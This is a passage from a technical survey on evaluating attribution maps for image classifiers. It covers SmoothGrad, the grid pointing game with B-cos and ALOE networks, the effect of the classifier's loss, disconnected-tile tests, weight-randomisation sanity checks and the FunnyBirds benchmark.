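### The case against gradients, and two replies

A gradient reliably describes the effect of an infinitesimal change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always distinguishes a feature that affects the output from one that barely does. But a derivative can fluctuate sharply from one point to the next, which is a likely reason raw gradient maps look noisy. The derivative is also zero wherever the output has levelled off.

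One reply is to smooth. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analyse SmoothGrad. If the noisy copies $\tilde x$ of the input have Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, the average gradient tends to

$$a_i=\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(\tilde x_i,\,f(\tilde x)\big)}{\sigma^2}.$$

They also prove that a version of LIME that fits a linear model to the same noisy copies, without weighting or a penalty, converges to the same scores. Gradient and perturbation methods are therefore more closely related than they appear, although adding noise to a pixel is not the same as removing it. Smoothing also makes the maps stable. If the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, the maps of two inputs a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $Gd/(2\sigma)$, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves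 this bound.

More noise also makes the map describe a wider neighbourhood. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has levelled off at $x=2$, so smoothing recovers some of the missing credit there only by including derivatives from points further away. The average derivative at $x=2$ is 0.02 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.16 when the standard deviation is 1.

Path methods deal with flat regions more thoroughly, but their scores then depend on how the model behaves far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear methods can fail even for tiny changes, where the plain gradient succeeds. Using a path method to correct for saturation therefore gives up reliability for tiny changes, the only case where gradients are reliable.

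### The case against perturbations, and training on masked inputs

Perturbation methods measure finite changes, but the altered inputs may be out of distribution. Bhalla and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells cows from camels. The sky should not matter, but painting it a uniform colour may make the picture so unusual that the prediction changes, so the sky looks important. Replacing the sky with realistic content from a generative model avoids this problem but introduces that model's biases.

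Bhalla and colleagues propose to change the classifier instead, so that erasing irrelevant parts of the input no longer disturbs it. Their theorem covers a method that searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the prediction nearly unchanged when the other pixels are replaced. The method finds the correct set if the model is an ideal predictor and is robust to the particular replacement used, but it fails without this robustness. The theorem also requires that the evidence contain no duplicates, which excludes the "or" function, because either of its two witnesses alone is enough to keep the prediction.

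In practice nobody knows in advance which parts are irrelevant, so Distractor Erasure Tuning alternates between finding a small mask for each training image and tuning the model so that its output on the masked image matches its output on the full one. A further term keeps the tuned model's predictions close to the original's. Tuning makes masked images familiar to the model, which removes the cause of the objection. But the resulting attributions explain the tuned model, and they apply to the original only as far as the two models work alike. The method therefore loses the main convenience of post-hoc attribution, which is explaining a model without changing it.

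## Image mosaics: the grid pointing game

To test whether a trained network's attributions point to the right part of an image, researchers need images for which they already know the right part. An ordinary photograph of a dog on a lawn won't do, because the network may be relying on the lawn. In 2021 the developers of CoDA-Nets instead tested their networks on mosaics of several photographs. If one tile shows a dog and the others show different objects, the evidence for "dog" should lie in the dog's tile, whether the network relies on the dog or the lawn. This test, called the grid pointing game, supplies much of the numerical support for the claim that B-cos maps locate evidence better than post-hoc maps do.

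### How the test works

The experimenter runs the network on ordinary test photographs and, within each class, ranks the correctly classified ones by the network's confidence. For a 3×3 mosaic, the experimenter then draws nine classes at random, takes the most confidently classified photograph of each class that hasn't been used in an earlier mosaic, and pastes the nine together. Tiles 224 pixels wide make a mosaic 672 pixels wide, which a convolutional network can process without retraining because it slides the same filters over an image of any size and averages the results at the end. The experimenter computes nine attribution maps, one for the logit of each class in the mosaic, and measures how much of each map falls in that class's tile.

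The score for tile $i$ is its share of all the positive attribution:

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{tile } i}A^+(p)}{\sum_j\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{tile } j}A^+(p)},\qquad A^+(p)=\max(A(p),0).$$

Here $A(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ for the class shown in tile $i$. A method's localisation score is the average of $L_i$ over tiles and mosaics.

Suppose the map for "dog" contains +12 of positive and −2 of negative attribution in the dog's tile, and +3 and −5 in the other eight tiles together. The logit is their sum, 8. The score excludes negative attributions, so it is $12/(12+3)=80\%$.

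A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 11.1% on a 3×3 mosaic and 25% on a 2×2 mosaic. Any map that is the same for every class gets the same scores on average, because its shares in the tiles add up to 100%. A score of 40% is therefore much better on nine tiles than on four. A method can score below chance if it puts most of its positive attribution in the wrong tiles.

### Results for B-cos networks

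In 2023, Böhle and colleagues used 500 mosaics to make two comparisons, applying post-hoc methods to the B-cos networks and to published conventional networks of the same architectures. The table gives some of their results, with Integrated Gradients as the post-hoc method.

| Localisation score (%) | Integrated Gradients, conventional network | Integrated Gradients, B-cos network | Model-inherent map, B-cos network |
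|---|---|---|---|
| *3×3 mosaics, chance 11.1* | | | |
| VGG-11 | 21.1 | 59.2 | 85.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 26.9 | 57.5 | 90.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 24.9 | 46.3 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-50, 600 epochs | 27.6 | 45.2 | 86.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 600 epochs | 23.1 | 31.9 | 69.6 |
| *2×2 mosaics, chance 25* | | | |
| ViT-B | 42.1 | 55.2 | 74.6 |
| ViT-B with convolutional layers in front | 42.0 | 57.9 | 86.5 |

On ResNet-50, the model-inherent map on the B-cos network scores 63.3 points higher than Integrated Gradients on the conventional network. This comparison changes both the network and the explanation. Switching to the B-cos network while keeping Integrated Gradients adds 30.6 points, and then switching to the model-inherent map adds the other 32.7. Both changes raise the score for all 11 convolutional networks with the standard training schedule, by 18 to 38 points for the network and 26 to 49 for the explanation.

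The network affects the comparison between the two kinds of attribution. B-cos maps can't be read from a conventional network, and nearly all the post-hoc methods that Böhle and colleagues tried scored higher on B-cos networks than on conventional ones. They report an exception for Grad-CAM on VGG, and suspect that the nonlinearity of the B-cos versions of VGG's final dense layers disturbs the gradients.

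More accurate classifiers did not always have better maps. Longer training made the B-cos ResNet-50 more accurate but lowered its localisation score by 4 points. Among the convolutional networks, the B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny lost the most accuracy and had the lowest localisation score.

Böhle and colleagues compared the model-inherent map with seven post-hoc methods, including DeepLIFT, LIME and Grad-CAM, on several architectures. The model-inherent map scored highest on the B-cos networks, and no post-hoc method explained a conventional network as well as the model-inherent map explained its B-cos counterpart. Grad-CAM also scored well, although its maps are much coarser.

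This test does not penalise coarse attribution maps, because the score depends only on which tile each position falls in. On a 672-pixel mosaic, the last grid of a ResNet has 21 by 21 positions, 49 in each tile. LIME benefits in the same way, because it scores whole segments of the image rather than pixels. A coarse map also has fewer neighbouring positive and negative values, so less stray positive attribution falls in the wrong tiles.

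Grad-CAM's success is only partly a success for post-hoc attribution, because on a conventional ResNet or DenseNet its map consists of the positive terms of the network's own final sum. So an exact sum near the end of such a network can locate evidence well at the scale of a tile, while Input×Gradient, which carries the sum back to the pixels, usually cannot.

### Transformers

Vision transformers were a problem to test on mosaics because attention connects every patch with every other from the first layer on. Böhle and colleagues therefore moved a window the size of one photograph across the mosaic in half-tile steps and applied the transformer to each window. They used 2×2 mosaics to limit the computation.

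The plain B-cos transformers scored between 69.8% and 74.6%. Placing four convolutional layers in front of the transformer raised the scores to between 86.5% and 87.4%. Böhle and colleagues suggest that these layers give the transformer more meaningful patches, so it is less likely to mix similar-looking but unrelated patches in its first attention layers. The maps also became less sparse and changed less when the photograph moved by a few pixels.

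In these experiments, the model-inherent map scored 12 to 30 points higher than Integrated Gradients on the same network. Switching from a conventional to a B-cos transformer raised the Integrated Gradients score by 13 to 18 points.

Attention rollout, a popular method for transformers, multiplies the average attention matrices of successive layers and gives the same map for every class. It scored 25%, which is chance, as any method with this property must under the definition of the score. The result shows that rollout can't distinguish one class from another, but it doesn't show that attention lacks information about where things are in the picture.

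### ALOE on DINOv3 and SigLIP2

Maser and colleagues ran the test on much stronger image encoders. They compared the model-inherent maps of ALOE students, which are B-cos copies trained to imitate conventional teachers, with post-hoc maps of those teachers. Their mosaics also had four tiles, so chance was 25%.

| Localisation score (%) | Integrated Gradients, teacher | AttnLRP, teacher | Model-inherent map, ALOE student |
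|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, ViT-S | 32.8 | 52.9 | 79.6 |
| DINOv3, ViT-B | 36.2 | 62.0 | 82.7 |
| DINOv3, ViT-L | 38.4 | 64.7 | 80.7 |
| SigLIP2, ViT-B | 38.8 | 54.4 | 81.0 |
| SigLIP2, ViT-L | 38.0 | 48.0 | 78.2 |
| Trained with labels, ViT-B | 43.1 | 55.8 | 82.5 |

The paper's main text gives 84.2% for the SigLIP2 ViT-B student, but its table gives 81.0%. The table's figure is probably right, since it fits the 26.6-point lead over AttnLRP that the paper reports in several places.

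The size of the student's lead depends heavily on the post-hoc method it is compared with. On the DINOv3 ViT-B teacher, the student leads Integrated Gradients by 46 points but AttnLRP by 21. Two other methods for transformers, LeGrad and one by Hila Chefer and colleagues, scored only about 34% on this teacher. The lead over AttnLRP narrows as the DINOv3 teacher gets larger, from 27 points for ViT-S to 16 for ViT-L, but SigLIP2 shows no such trend.

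ALOE did more to preserve accuracy than to improve localisation. Maser and colleagues describe its localisation scores as competitive with those of plain B-cosification, which loses considerably more accuracy on these encoders.

They also applied the four post-hoc methods to the DINOv3 students. Three scored between 14 and 33 points higher than on the teachers, so much of the improvement again came from the network. The fourth, AttnLRP, gained 7.7 points on the smallest student but lost 0.7 on ViT-B and 4.3 on ViT-L. The network's own decomposition still scored clearly higher than the post-hoc methods on these networks. On the ViT-B student, the model-inherent map scored 82.7%, while every post-hoc method stayed below 70%.

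### Changing only the classifier's loss

The B-cos networks in the 2023 study also differed from the conventional networks in their training loss. Böhle and colleagues trained the B-cos networks with binary cross-entropy, whereas the published conventional networks had been trained with the usual softmax loss. In *How to Probe* (2025), Gairola, Böhle and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss. They froze all of a trained network except its classification layer, trained that layer once with each loss, and compared the resulting attribution maps.

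Because the softmax loss depends only on differences between logits, a classification layer can add the same amount to every logit without changing any probability or the loss, and the amount can differ from image to image. If the layer has weight vectors $w_c$ and receives the features $a$, adding one vector $v$ to every $w_c$ gives

$$\frac{e^{(w_c+v)\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k+v)\cdot a}}=\frac{e^{w_c\cdot a}\,e^{v\cdot a}}{e^{v\cdot a}\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot a}}=\frac{e^{w_c\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot a}} .$$

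The extra amount $v\cdot a$ is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the probabilities and leaves the predictions unchanged, but it remains in each logit and therefore in the attribution. In the dog example, suppose a new layer adds 3 units of positive attribution in each of the nine tiles, at pixels that had none before. The dog's tile then contains 15 units and the other tiles 27 in total, so the score falls from 80% to $15/42$, or about 36%.

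Gairola and colleagues showed this with two layers that were equivalent under the softmax loss. LRP explanations of the class "bighorn" scored 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other. Unlike the softmax loss, binary cross-entropy favors one layer over the other, because a positive shift in the logits of absent classes raises the loss. A layer trained with it learns to keep those logits low, which should leave less positive attribution for "dog" in the bus's tile.

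The next table gives the results for ResNet-50 networks that had originally learned from labelled photographs. The mosaics had nine tiles.

| Localisation score (%) | Softmax loss | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| **B-cos network** | | |
| Model-inherent map | 15 | 87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 24 | 86 |
| Grad-CAM | 14 | 72 |
| Input×Gradient | 15 | 65 |
| **Conventional network** | | |
| Grad-CAM | 16 | 42 |
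| LRP | 9 | 32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14 | 28 |
| Input×Gradient | 10 | 18 |

The choice of loss barely affected accuracy, which rose from 75.5% to 75.6% for the conventional network and from 72.4% to 73.7% for the B-cos network. Yet the score of the model-inherent map rose by 72 points. With both losses, the map accounted exactly for the logit, apart from any small numerical error, but with the softmax loss it scored little better than chance.

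Transformers showed the same pattern. Binary cross-entropy raised the score of the model-inherent map from 61% to 84% for a B-cos transformer trained with labels, and from 47% to 80% for one trained with DINO, which needs no labels. On the corresponding conventional transformers, the score of the method by Chefer and colleagues rose from 34% to 50% and from 31% to 43%.

However, Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM sometimes got worse on conventional networks trained without labels. Gairola and colleagues attribute Input×Gradient's behaviour to the noisy gradients of such networks, and Grad-CAM's to its tendency to focus on the background in self-supervised models.

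One result suggests that differences of a few points should be interpreted cautiously. Gairola and colleagues report that attention rollout improved by 0.4 to 4.8 points with binary cross-entropy. But attention rollout uses only the attention matrices, which belong to the frozen part of the network, so the new classification layer can't have changed them. The difference may come from the choice of mosaics or another detail of the evaluation. The gains of 20 points or more are much too large to dismiss this way.

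### How much of the B-cos advantage this explains

Comparing the two losses and two kinds of network shows roughly how much each change contributes. With binary cross-entropy, the model-inherent map of the B-cos ResNet-50 scored 87%, while Integrated Gradients on the conventional network with the softmax loss scored 14%. Switching the conventional network to binary cross-entropy raised the Integrated Gradients score to 28%, closing about a fifth of the 73-point gap. Grad-CAM, the best post-hoc method on the conventional network, still scored 45 points below the B-cos map.

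Starting the calculation from the B-cos network gives a very different answer. Going back to the softmax loss lowered that network's score from 87% to 15%, only 1 point above Integrated Gradients on the conventional network, so by this calculation the loss accounts for almost the whole advantage. No single percentage can describe the loss's contribution, because the two changes work much better together than separately. On networks trained with labels, the B-cos architecture alone did little to improve localisation, and binary cross-entropy alone helped only somewhat.

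Gairola and colleagues retrained only the classification layer. Training a whole conventional network with binary cross-entropy might help more, because the earlier layers could also learn features that do not respond to absent classes. This is plausible given their results for networks trained without labels, whose earlier layers had never been trained with a softmax loss over the ImageNet classes. The table below shows their scores for ResNet-50.

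| How the network learned | LRP, conventional: softmax → binary | Integrated Gradients, conventional: binary | Model-inherent map, B-cos: softmax → binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50 → 80 | 69 | 48 → 81 |
| BYOL | 48 → 66 | 83 | 43 → 71 |
| DINO | 52 → 92 | 70 | 43 → 80 |

With the right loss, the conventional networks scored about as well as or better than their B-cos counterparts. LRP on the conventional DINO network scored 12 points more than the model-inherent map on the B-cos version. For BYOL, Integrated Gradients on the conventional network also scored 12 points more, and for MoCo v2 the best post-hoc score was within a point of the B-cos score. These are the strongest results against the claim that model-inherent maps locate evidence better, and they come from a study by several of the people who developed B-cos networks.

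LRP does require the user to choose rules. Gairola and colleagues used a combination that had worked particularly well in earlier studies, and a less suitable one might have scored lower. LRP and Integrated Gradients did much worse on the conventional network trained with labels, at 32% and 28%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The advantage of B-cos networks therefore depends heavily on how the conventional network was trained.

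The lead on a single network also changed. On the B-cos ResNet-50 with binary cross-entropy, the model-inherent map led Integrated Gradients by only 1 point in this study (87% to 86%), compared with 32.7 points in 2023 (90.2% to 57.5%). The lead shrank mostly because Integrated Gradients scored higher. Both studies used 50 steps to approximate the integral, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Until someone finds it, the large lead over post-hoc methods on the same convolutional network is less secure than the lead over the conventional network trained with labels.

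For a conventional ResNet-50, the closest counterpart to the B-cos map is Input×Gradient, which gives the terms of the network's own sum except the biases. It scored only 10% when the network was trained with the softmax loss and 18% with binary cross-entropy.

Alignment seems to help independently of the loss. Gairola and colleagues replaced the single classification layer with three layers and trained them all with binary cross-entropy. When these were B-cos layers on top of a conventional network, the score of Integrated Gradients rose from 69% to 83% for MoCo v2, from 83% to 85% for BYOL and from 70% to 89% for DINO, and accuracy rose too. Three conventional layers also improved accuracy but lowered the mosaic scores on the conventional networks. The extra capacity alone can't explain the gain in localisation, since both versions had it. A small B-cos classifier on an ordinary network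 may therefore provide much of the benefit without converting the whole network.

For the ALOE comparison, Maser and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of each student and teacher, but they do not state which loss they used. If they used the softmax loss, the maps for both could be less specific to a class than they need to be. The large gap in their table is good evidence that the students localise better than the teachers under the same procedure, but a different loss could narrow or widen it.

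### Are mosaics a fair test?

A mosaic has sharp seams, several unrelated scenes and objects that are smaller than usual relative to the whole image, so a network may process it differently from its training images. The test assumes that the network still extracts similar features from each tile and recognises each photograph locally.

For convolutional networks, Böhle and colleagues reply that the artificial layout has little effect on the filters because they are local. That is reasonable for the early layers, and for most positions well inside a tile. But the last layers have receptive fields large enough to cross the seams, so a position in the bus's tile can respond to the dog in the next tile. Positive attribution at that position may correctly show that the network used information from across the boundary. Stricter versions of the test remove this possibility by disconnecting the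 tiles inside the network.

Sliding windows address the same problem for transformers. Each window is the size of the training images, and the transformer can't attend to anything outside it. With four tiles and half-tile steps, there are nine windows. Four contain exactly one photograph, four contain halves of two, and one contains a quarter of each. The test is therefore a compromise between separate photographs and a true mosaic.

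In the four windows with a single photograph, attribution can't leak from one tile to another, but a window that shows only a bus can still produce positive attribution for "dog". The score therefore depends on how much evidence for an absent class the network finds in an ordinary photograph, and only partly on how well the method separates regions. This helps explain the large effect of binary cross-entropy, which directly discourages high logits for absent classes.

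Smoothing a map can also change its score. Böhle and colleagues averaged each ImageNet map with a 15 by 15 pixel kernel before scoring it, except for Grad-CAM maps, which are already coarse. They smoothed the maps because the score ignores negative attributions, even when a negative pixel nearly cancels a positive one next to it. Suppose smoothing cancels one unit of positive against one unit of negative attribution in the dog's tile, and two units of each across the other tiles. The positive total falls from 12 to 11 in the dog's tile and from 3 to 1 in the others, so the score rises from 80% to 92%, although the net attribution in each tile is unchanged.

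This smoothing is fairer to methods with speckled maps, and Böhle and colleagues applied it to the post-hoc pixel maps as well as their own. The kernel is small compared with the 224-pixel-wide tiles, so it moves little attribution between them. But the score then describes the smoothed map instead of the exact pixel contributions, so a network could score well even if it had large contributions that cancel within a few pixels.

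The mosaics use only photographs that the network classifies correctly and confidently, so each tile probably contains evidence the network can recognise. Without that evidence, the test would have no right answer. But the results then don't cover the cases in which people most want an explanation, such as mistakes and close decisions. Because the selection depends on each network's confidence, two networks may also receive different mosaics. This is a problem when comparing a B-cos network with a conventional one, but not when comparing post-hoc methods on one network.

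Gairola et al. and Maser et al. also have to discard maps that contain no positive attribution, because the formula for the score would divide by zero. As a result, a method is not penalized for finding no evidence for a class that is plainly present. A method can also score 100% with a single positive pixel, as long as that pixel is in the right tile.

The most serious objection is that a wrong tile can contain real evidence. A mosaic may include two breeds of dog, and floppy ears in one tile can raise the logit of the other breed. An exact map should then show a positive contribution from those ears, but the score counts it as an error. A less faithful method that left it out would score higher.

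Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this. When they kept only the most strongly contributing pixels of the model-inherent map, about 11,300, or 2.5% of the mosaic, the score improved, so the largest contributions lie in the right tile more reliably than the rest. This supports their view that much of the attribution in the wrong tiles is weak, but it can't show whether those weak contributions are real evidence or noise.

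The two equivalent layers, which scored 65.7% and 11.9%, have logits that differ by a shared shift, so accurate attributions of those logits should differ too. The lower score shows that a raw logit can be a poor quantity to explain when the user wants to know why the network predicted one class rather than another, but it does not prove that LRP misrepresented the network.

Subtracting the average logit of all classes before computing the map would remove the shift without retraining, because every class's weights contain the same vector $v$. Böhle and colleagues used this correction to remove the bright image edges from their maps, but the scores above are for raw logits. These scores therefore depend both on how well the method attributes a logit and on how much of that logit is specific to its class. A comparison with corrected logits would separate the two effects.

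Gairola and colleagues defend the mosaics for two reasons: they are a controlled check with an approximately known answer, and they test whether an explanation changes with the class. The second reason is stronger. A high score shows that the maps for "dog" and "bus" highlight different photographs, as they should. Within the dog's tile, however, a map that highlights only the lawn scores the same as one that highlights only the dog, whichever of the two the network used.

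## Tests in which the right answer is known by construction

In an ordinary mosaic, a positive score in the wrong tile may be correct, because one dog's floppy ears can raise the logit for another breed. Researchers can rule out such cases by cutting the connections between some pixels and the logit, or by building the images themselves so that they know which parts carry the label.

### Disconnecting the tiles

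Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, test attribution methods on 2×2 mosaics of photographs. In their DiFull ("fully disconnected") test, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the classification layers. The logit for the dog in the top left tile comes only from that tile's copy, so pixels in the other three tiles cannot influence it, and any attribution to them is an error. The bottom right tile shows the same class as the top left, which exposes methods that highlight any dog.

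A less strict version, DiPart, keeps the separate classification layers but runs the convolutional layers over the whole mosaic. A position near a seam can then respond to the neighbouring tile, so a little attribution across the seam may be correct. The two versions gave similar results.

In 2023, Rao and colleagues extended the study from two convolutional networks to seven and added LRP. They applied each method at several depths, from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. The table summarises their results for VGG19 and ResNet-152.

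| Method | Ordinary mosaic, applied at the pixels | Ordinary mosaic, applied at the last grid | Disconnected tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients | poor | good | near perfect |
| LRP that follows positive contributions | good | good | near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | poor | good | highlights both tiles of the repeated class |
| Occlusion | weaker | better | good |
| RISE | poor | poor | poor |

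Gradient methods pass the disconnected test because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, and occlusion passes because covering such a pixel doesn't change the output. The contribution map of a B-cos network would also pass, because the network's effective weights for a disconnected tile are zero. The test therefore can't distinguish model-inherent attribution from the better post-hoc methods. Rao and colleagues describe it as a coarse check that any faithful method should pass, and it doesn't test whether the attribution within a tile is correct.

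Grad-CAM fails because it also multiplies the activations of the second dog by the averaged derivatives. It highlighted the invisible animals in the masked VGG16 for a similar reason. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM fail in the same way because they also give each feature map a single weight. Layer-CAM avoids the error by weighting each position separately. Averaging is harmless on an unmodified ResNet, so for that architecture the rewiring creates the conditions in which Grad-CAM fails.

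RISE fails because a pixel gets credit whenever a mask that leaves it visible also happens to leave the correct tile visible. With 1,000 random masks, RISE maps were reasonable for about half the mosaics and noisy for the rest.

### Comparing methods at the same depth

Grad-CAM scored much higher than Input×Gradient on ordinary mosaics, but the gap nearly disappeared when Rao and colleagues applied both methods at the last convolutional layer. When they applied Grad-CAM at VGG19's input pixels, it highlighted edges in all four tiles, and its median score was below the 25% that attribution spread evenly across the tiles would get.

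At the last grid, Input×Gradient is the same as HiResCAM, and it also passes the disconnected test. Pixel-level maps still contain some information about the right tile, but noise hides it. Rao and colleagues blurred the Integrated Gradients maps of VGG19 with a Gaussian kernel up to 257 pixels wide, on mosaics 448 pixels wide. With the widest kernel, the blurred pixel maps scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last grid. The two methods also tended to succeed on the same mosaics, with the rank correlation between their scores rising from 0.3 without blurring to 0.78 with it. Blurring Input×Gradient also helped on VGG19, but not on the ResNets or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation.

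They attribute this to batch normalisation, which centres the activations around zero and so makes the sign of each contribution nearly random. The biases then determine whether a feature counts for or against a class, but Input×Gradient leaves them out, and blurring cannot restore them. This supports the decision to remove biases from B-cos networks.

LRP's good results also call for caution, because they depend on a rule that passes relevance mostly or only to inputs that raised a neuron's value. When Rao and colleagues gave positive contributions little or no extra weight, LRP localised poorly at the pixels. They suspect that the rules that localise well preserve the signs found at the last layer, where localisation is already good, and ignore negative contributions in earlier layers.

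Such a rule can even credit pixels that have no influence on the output. Suppose a neuron receives 5 from the dog, and +4 and −4 from two units that both copy the same lawn pixel. The lawn pixel can't change the output, 5, but a rule that follows only positive contributions gives it 4/9 of the relevance. Adding both of its contributions gives $4-4=0$. Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network without changing its function can make LRP highlight pixels that do not affect the logit. LRP did do well, however, on the disconnected tiles as they had built them.

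### Replacing the weights with random ones

Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. It passed the disconnected test, although an earlier test had suggested that its maps reveal little about what a network has learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of a network should change when the network's weights change. For the linear function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. In deep networks, they replaced learned weights with random ones, either in a cascade through more and more layers until none of the training was left, or in a single layer while keeping the rest. They then compared the saliency maps from before and after randomisation.

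A second test trains the same architecture on shuffled labels. The resulting network can memorise its training images but learns nothing general about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The comparison used rank correlation and two measures of image similarity, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

Neither Guided Backpropagation nor Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, responded to changes in the weights or the labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two methods fully passed both tests. The paper also describes a handwritten zero for which most methods gave very similar maps whether the network was trained on real or random labels. Some measures showed a clear difference between maps that looked alike to a person, so the measurements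 were not always conclusive.

Later critics questioned what a failure means. A picture of a single digit on a black background has few places to put attribution, and Input×Gradient gives black pixels a score of 0 whatever the weights are. Two unrelated networks can therefore have similar maps because of the picture. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replaced such pictures with ones that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit, another the shape, and a third had random weights. The maps of the trained networks highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of the random network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version.

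*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that the original tests discarded the signs of the attributions, and that the same method can do well or badly depending on the model and the task. It argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Neither paper disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. Their criticism does make failing the test weaker evidence against a method. Passing was never strong evidence in a method's favor, since a map of pure noise would pass if the noise depended on the weights.

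BagNets and B-cos networks appeared after the 2018 tests. Their contributions add up to the logit, so new weights that change the logit must also change the map's total. They need not change its pattern, which is what the comparison measures. The contribution map $W(x)\odot x$ also keeps the image as a factor after randomisation, so it could still resemble the image. The six colour channels of B-cos networks reduce this problem, because a black pixel no longer has to score 0. The test can't measure exactness, because the map of a randomised B-cos network is as exact as that of a trained one.

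### FunnyBirds

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a set of artificial images to test whether a map ranks the parts of an object correctly, which neither of the earlier kinds of test shows. The set has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The designers chose these 50 combinations at random from the 2,592 possible with 4 beaks, 6 pairs of wings, 4 pairs of feet, 3 pairs of eyes and 9 tails. Viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary from image to image.

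Software can re-render any bird without its beak or tail. In half the training images, it removes zero to five parts at random, and every species that matches the remaining parts counts as a correct label. The training data therefore includes birds without beaks, whereas it usually wouldn't include photographs with a black patch over the beak.

Hesse and colleagues add up each map's attributions within each part to get the part's importance. They then compute three scores between 0 and 1:

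- **Completeness** tests whether the explanation marks the right parts as important. One component checks the marked parts against sets of parts that are enough to identify the species. Two more check whether the prediction survives when only the marked parts remain, and whether it changes when they disappear. The average of these three then counts equally with a penalty for marking parts or background objects that hardly affect the logit.
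- **Correctness** compares the importance of the parts with how far the logit falls when each part disappears. If $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, the score is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\rho$, so 0.5 means no relationship.
- **Contrastivity** takes two other species that each share two parts with the bird, with no overlap between the pairs. The explanation for each species should give more weight to the parts that belong to it.

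The next table gives scores for some of the 24 combinations they tested. The bias-free ResNet-50 is an $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, an earlier design by the same researchers, for which Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline equals the network's own sum.

| Network and attribution | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, own sum | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, own sum | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
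| Bias-free ResNet-50, own sum | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, Input×Gradient | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16, Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B, method by Chefer and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

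BagNet has the highest mean score. The B-cos network's mean is only 0.01 above that of Integrated Gradients on a conventional ResNet-50, and repeating the training changed the means of the networks checked by up to 0.039. Three post-hoc combinations in the table, on VGG16 and ViT-B, score higher than the B-cos network. The B-cos network has a clearer lead over Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 in correctness, where its score of 0.69 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for Integrated Gradients.

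On the 2023 image mosaics, the same two approaches were more than 60 points apart. One likely reason the two tests gave different results is that positive and negative attributions within a part can cancel in FunnyBirds but not in the localisation score, so a speckled map can still have accurate totals for beaks and tails.

The bias-free ResNet-50 supports this reading. Its sum has no alignment and is identical to Input×Gradient, yet its mean is only 0.03 below the B-cos network's. The same formula scores 0.64 on a conventional ResNet-50. At the level of whole parts, removing biases may matter more than aligning weights, although the two networks also differ in some details of architecture and training.

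BagNet's success partly reflects the design of the test. The correctness score measures how the output changes when one part is removed and the others stay, and in a BagNet this removal changes only the patches that touch the part. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the score treats a model as if it processed each part separately, which real models need not do. More than one set of parts can be enough to identify a bird, so removing parts one at a time can miss evidence that the model uses, as in the example with two witnesses. FunnyBirds also does not reveal BagNet's main weakness, its limited accuracy. The network classified every test bird correctly from patches 33 pixels wide, but it is far from perfect on ImageNet.

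The B-cos network was 96% accurate, compared with 100% for the conventional ResNet-50, and it relied more on the background. Removing a background object lowered its logit by at least 5% in 13% of cases, but almost never did so in the other networks.

### When a built-in explanation points to the wrong place

ProtoPNet, a network designed to explain itself that Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, had the lowest mean among the methods that can produce all three scores. For each class, it learns a set of prototypes, each of which comes from a patch of a training image. Given a new photograph, it compares each prototype with the features at every position of its last grid and keeps the highest similarity. The logit is a weighted sum of these similarities. The user sees a box around the matching region, next to the training patch it supposedly resembles.

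The sum over prototypes is exact, but the box is an interpretation and has the same receptive-field problem as a class activation map. The box may surround the wing when the beak produced the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) call this spatial misalignment in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They propose metrics for it and a compensation method that they report works on existing prototype networks.

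FunnyBirds makes other failures of the boxes easy to count because its designers know where each bird part is. Of 1,000 matching patches that Hesse and colleagues examined, only 51% contained a bird part that also appeared in the prototype. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% touched four or five parts, so they gave little indication of what the network had recognised.

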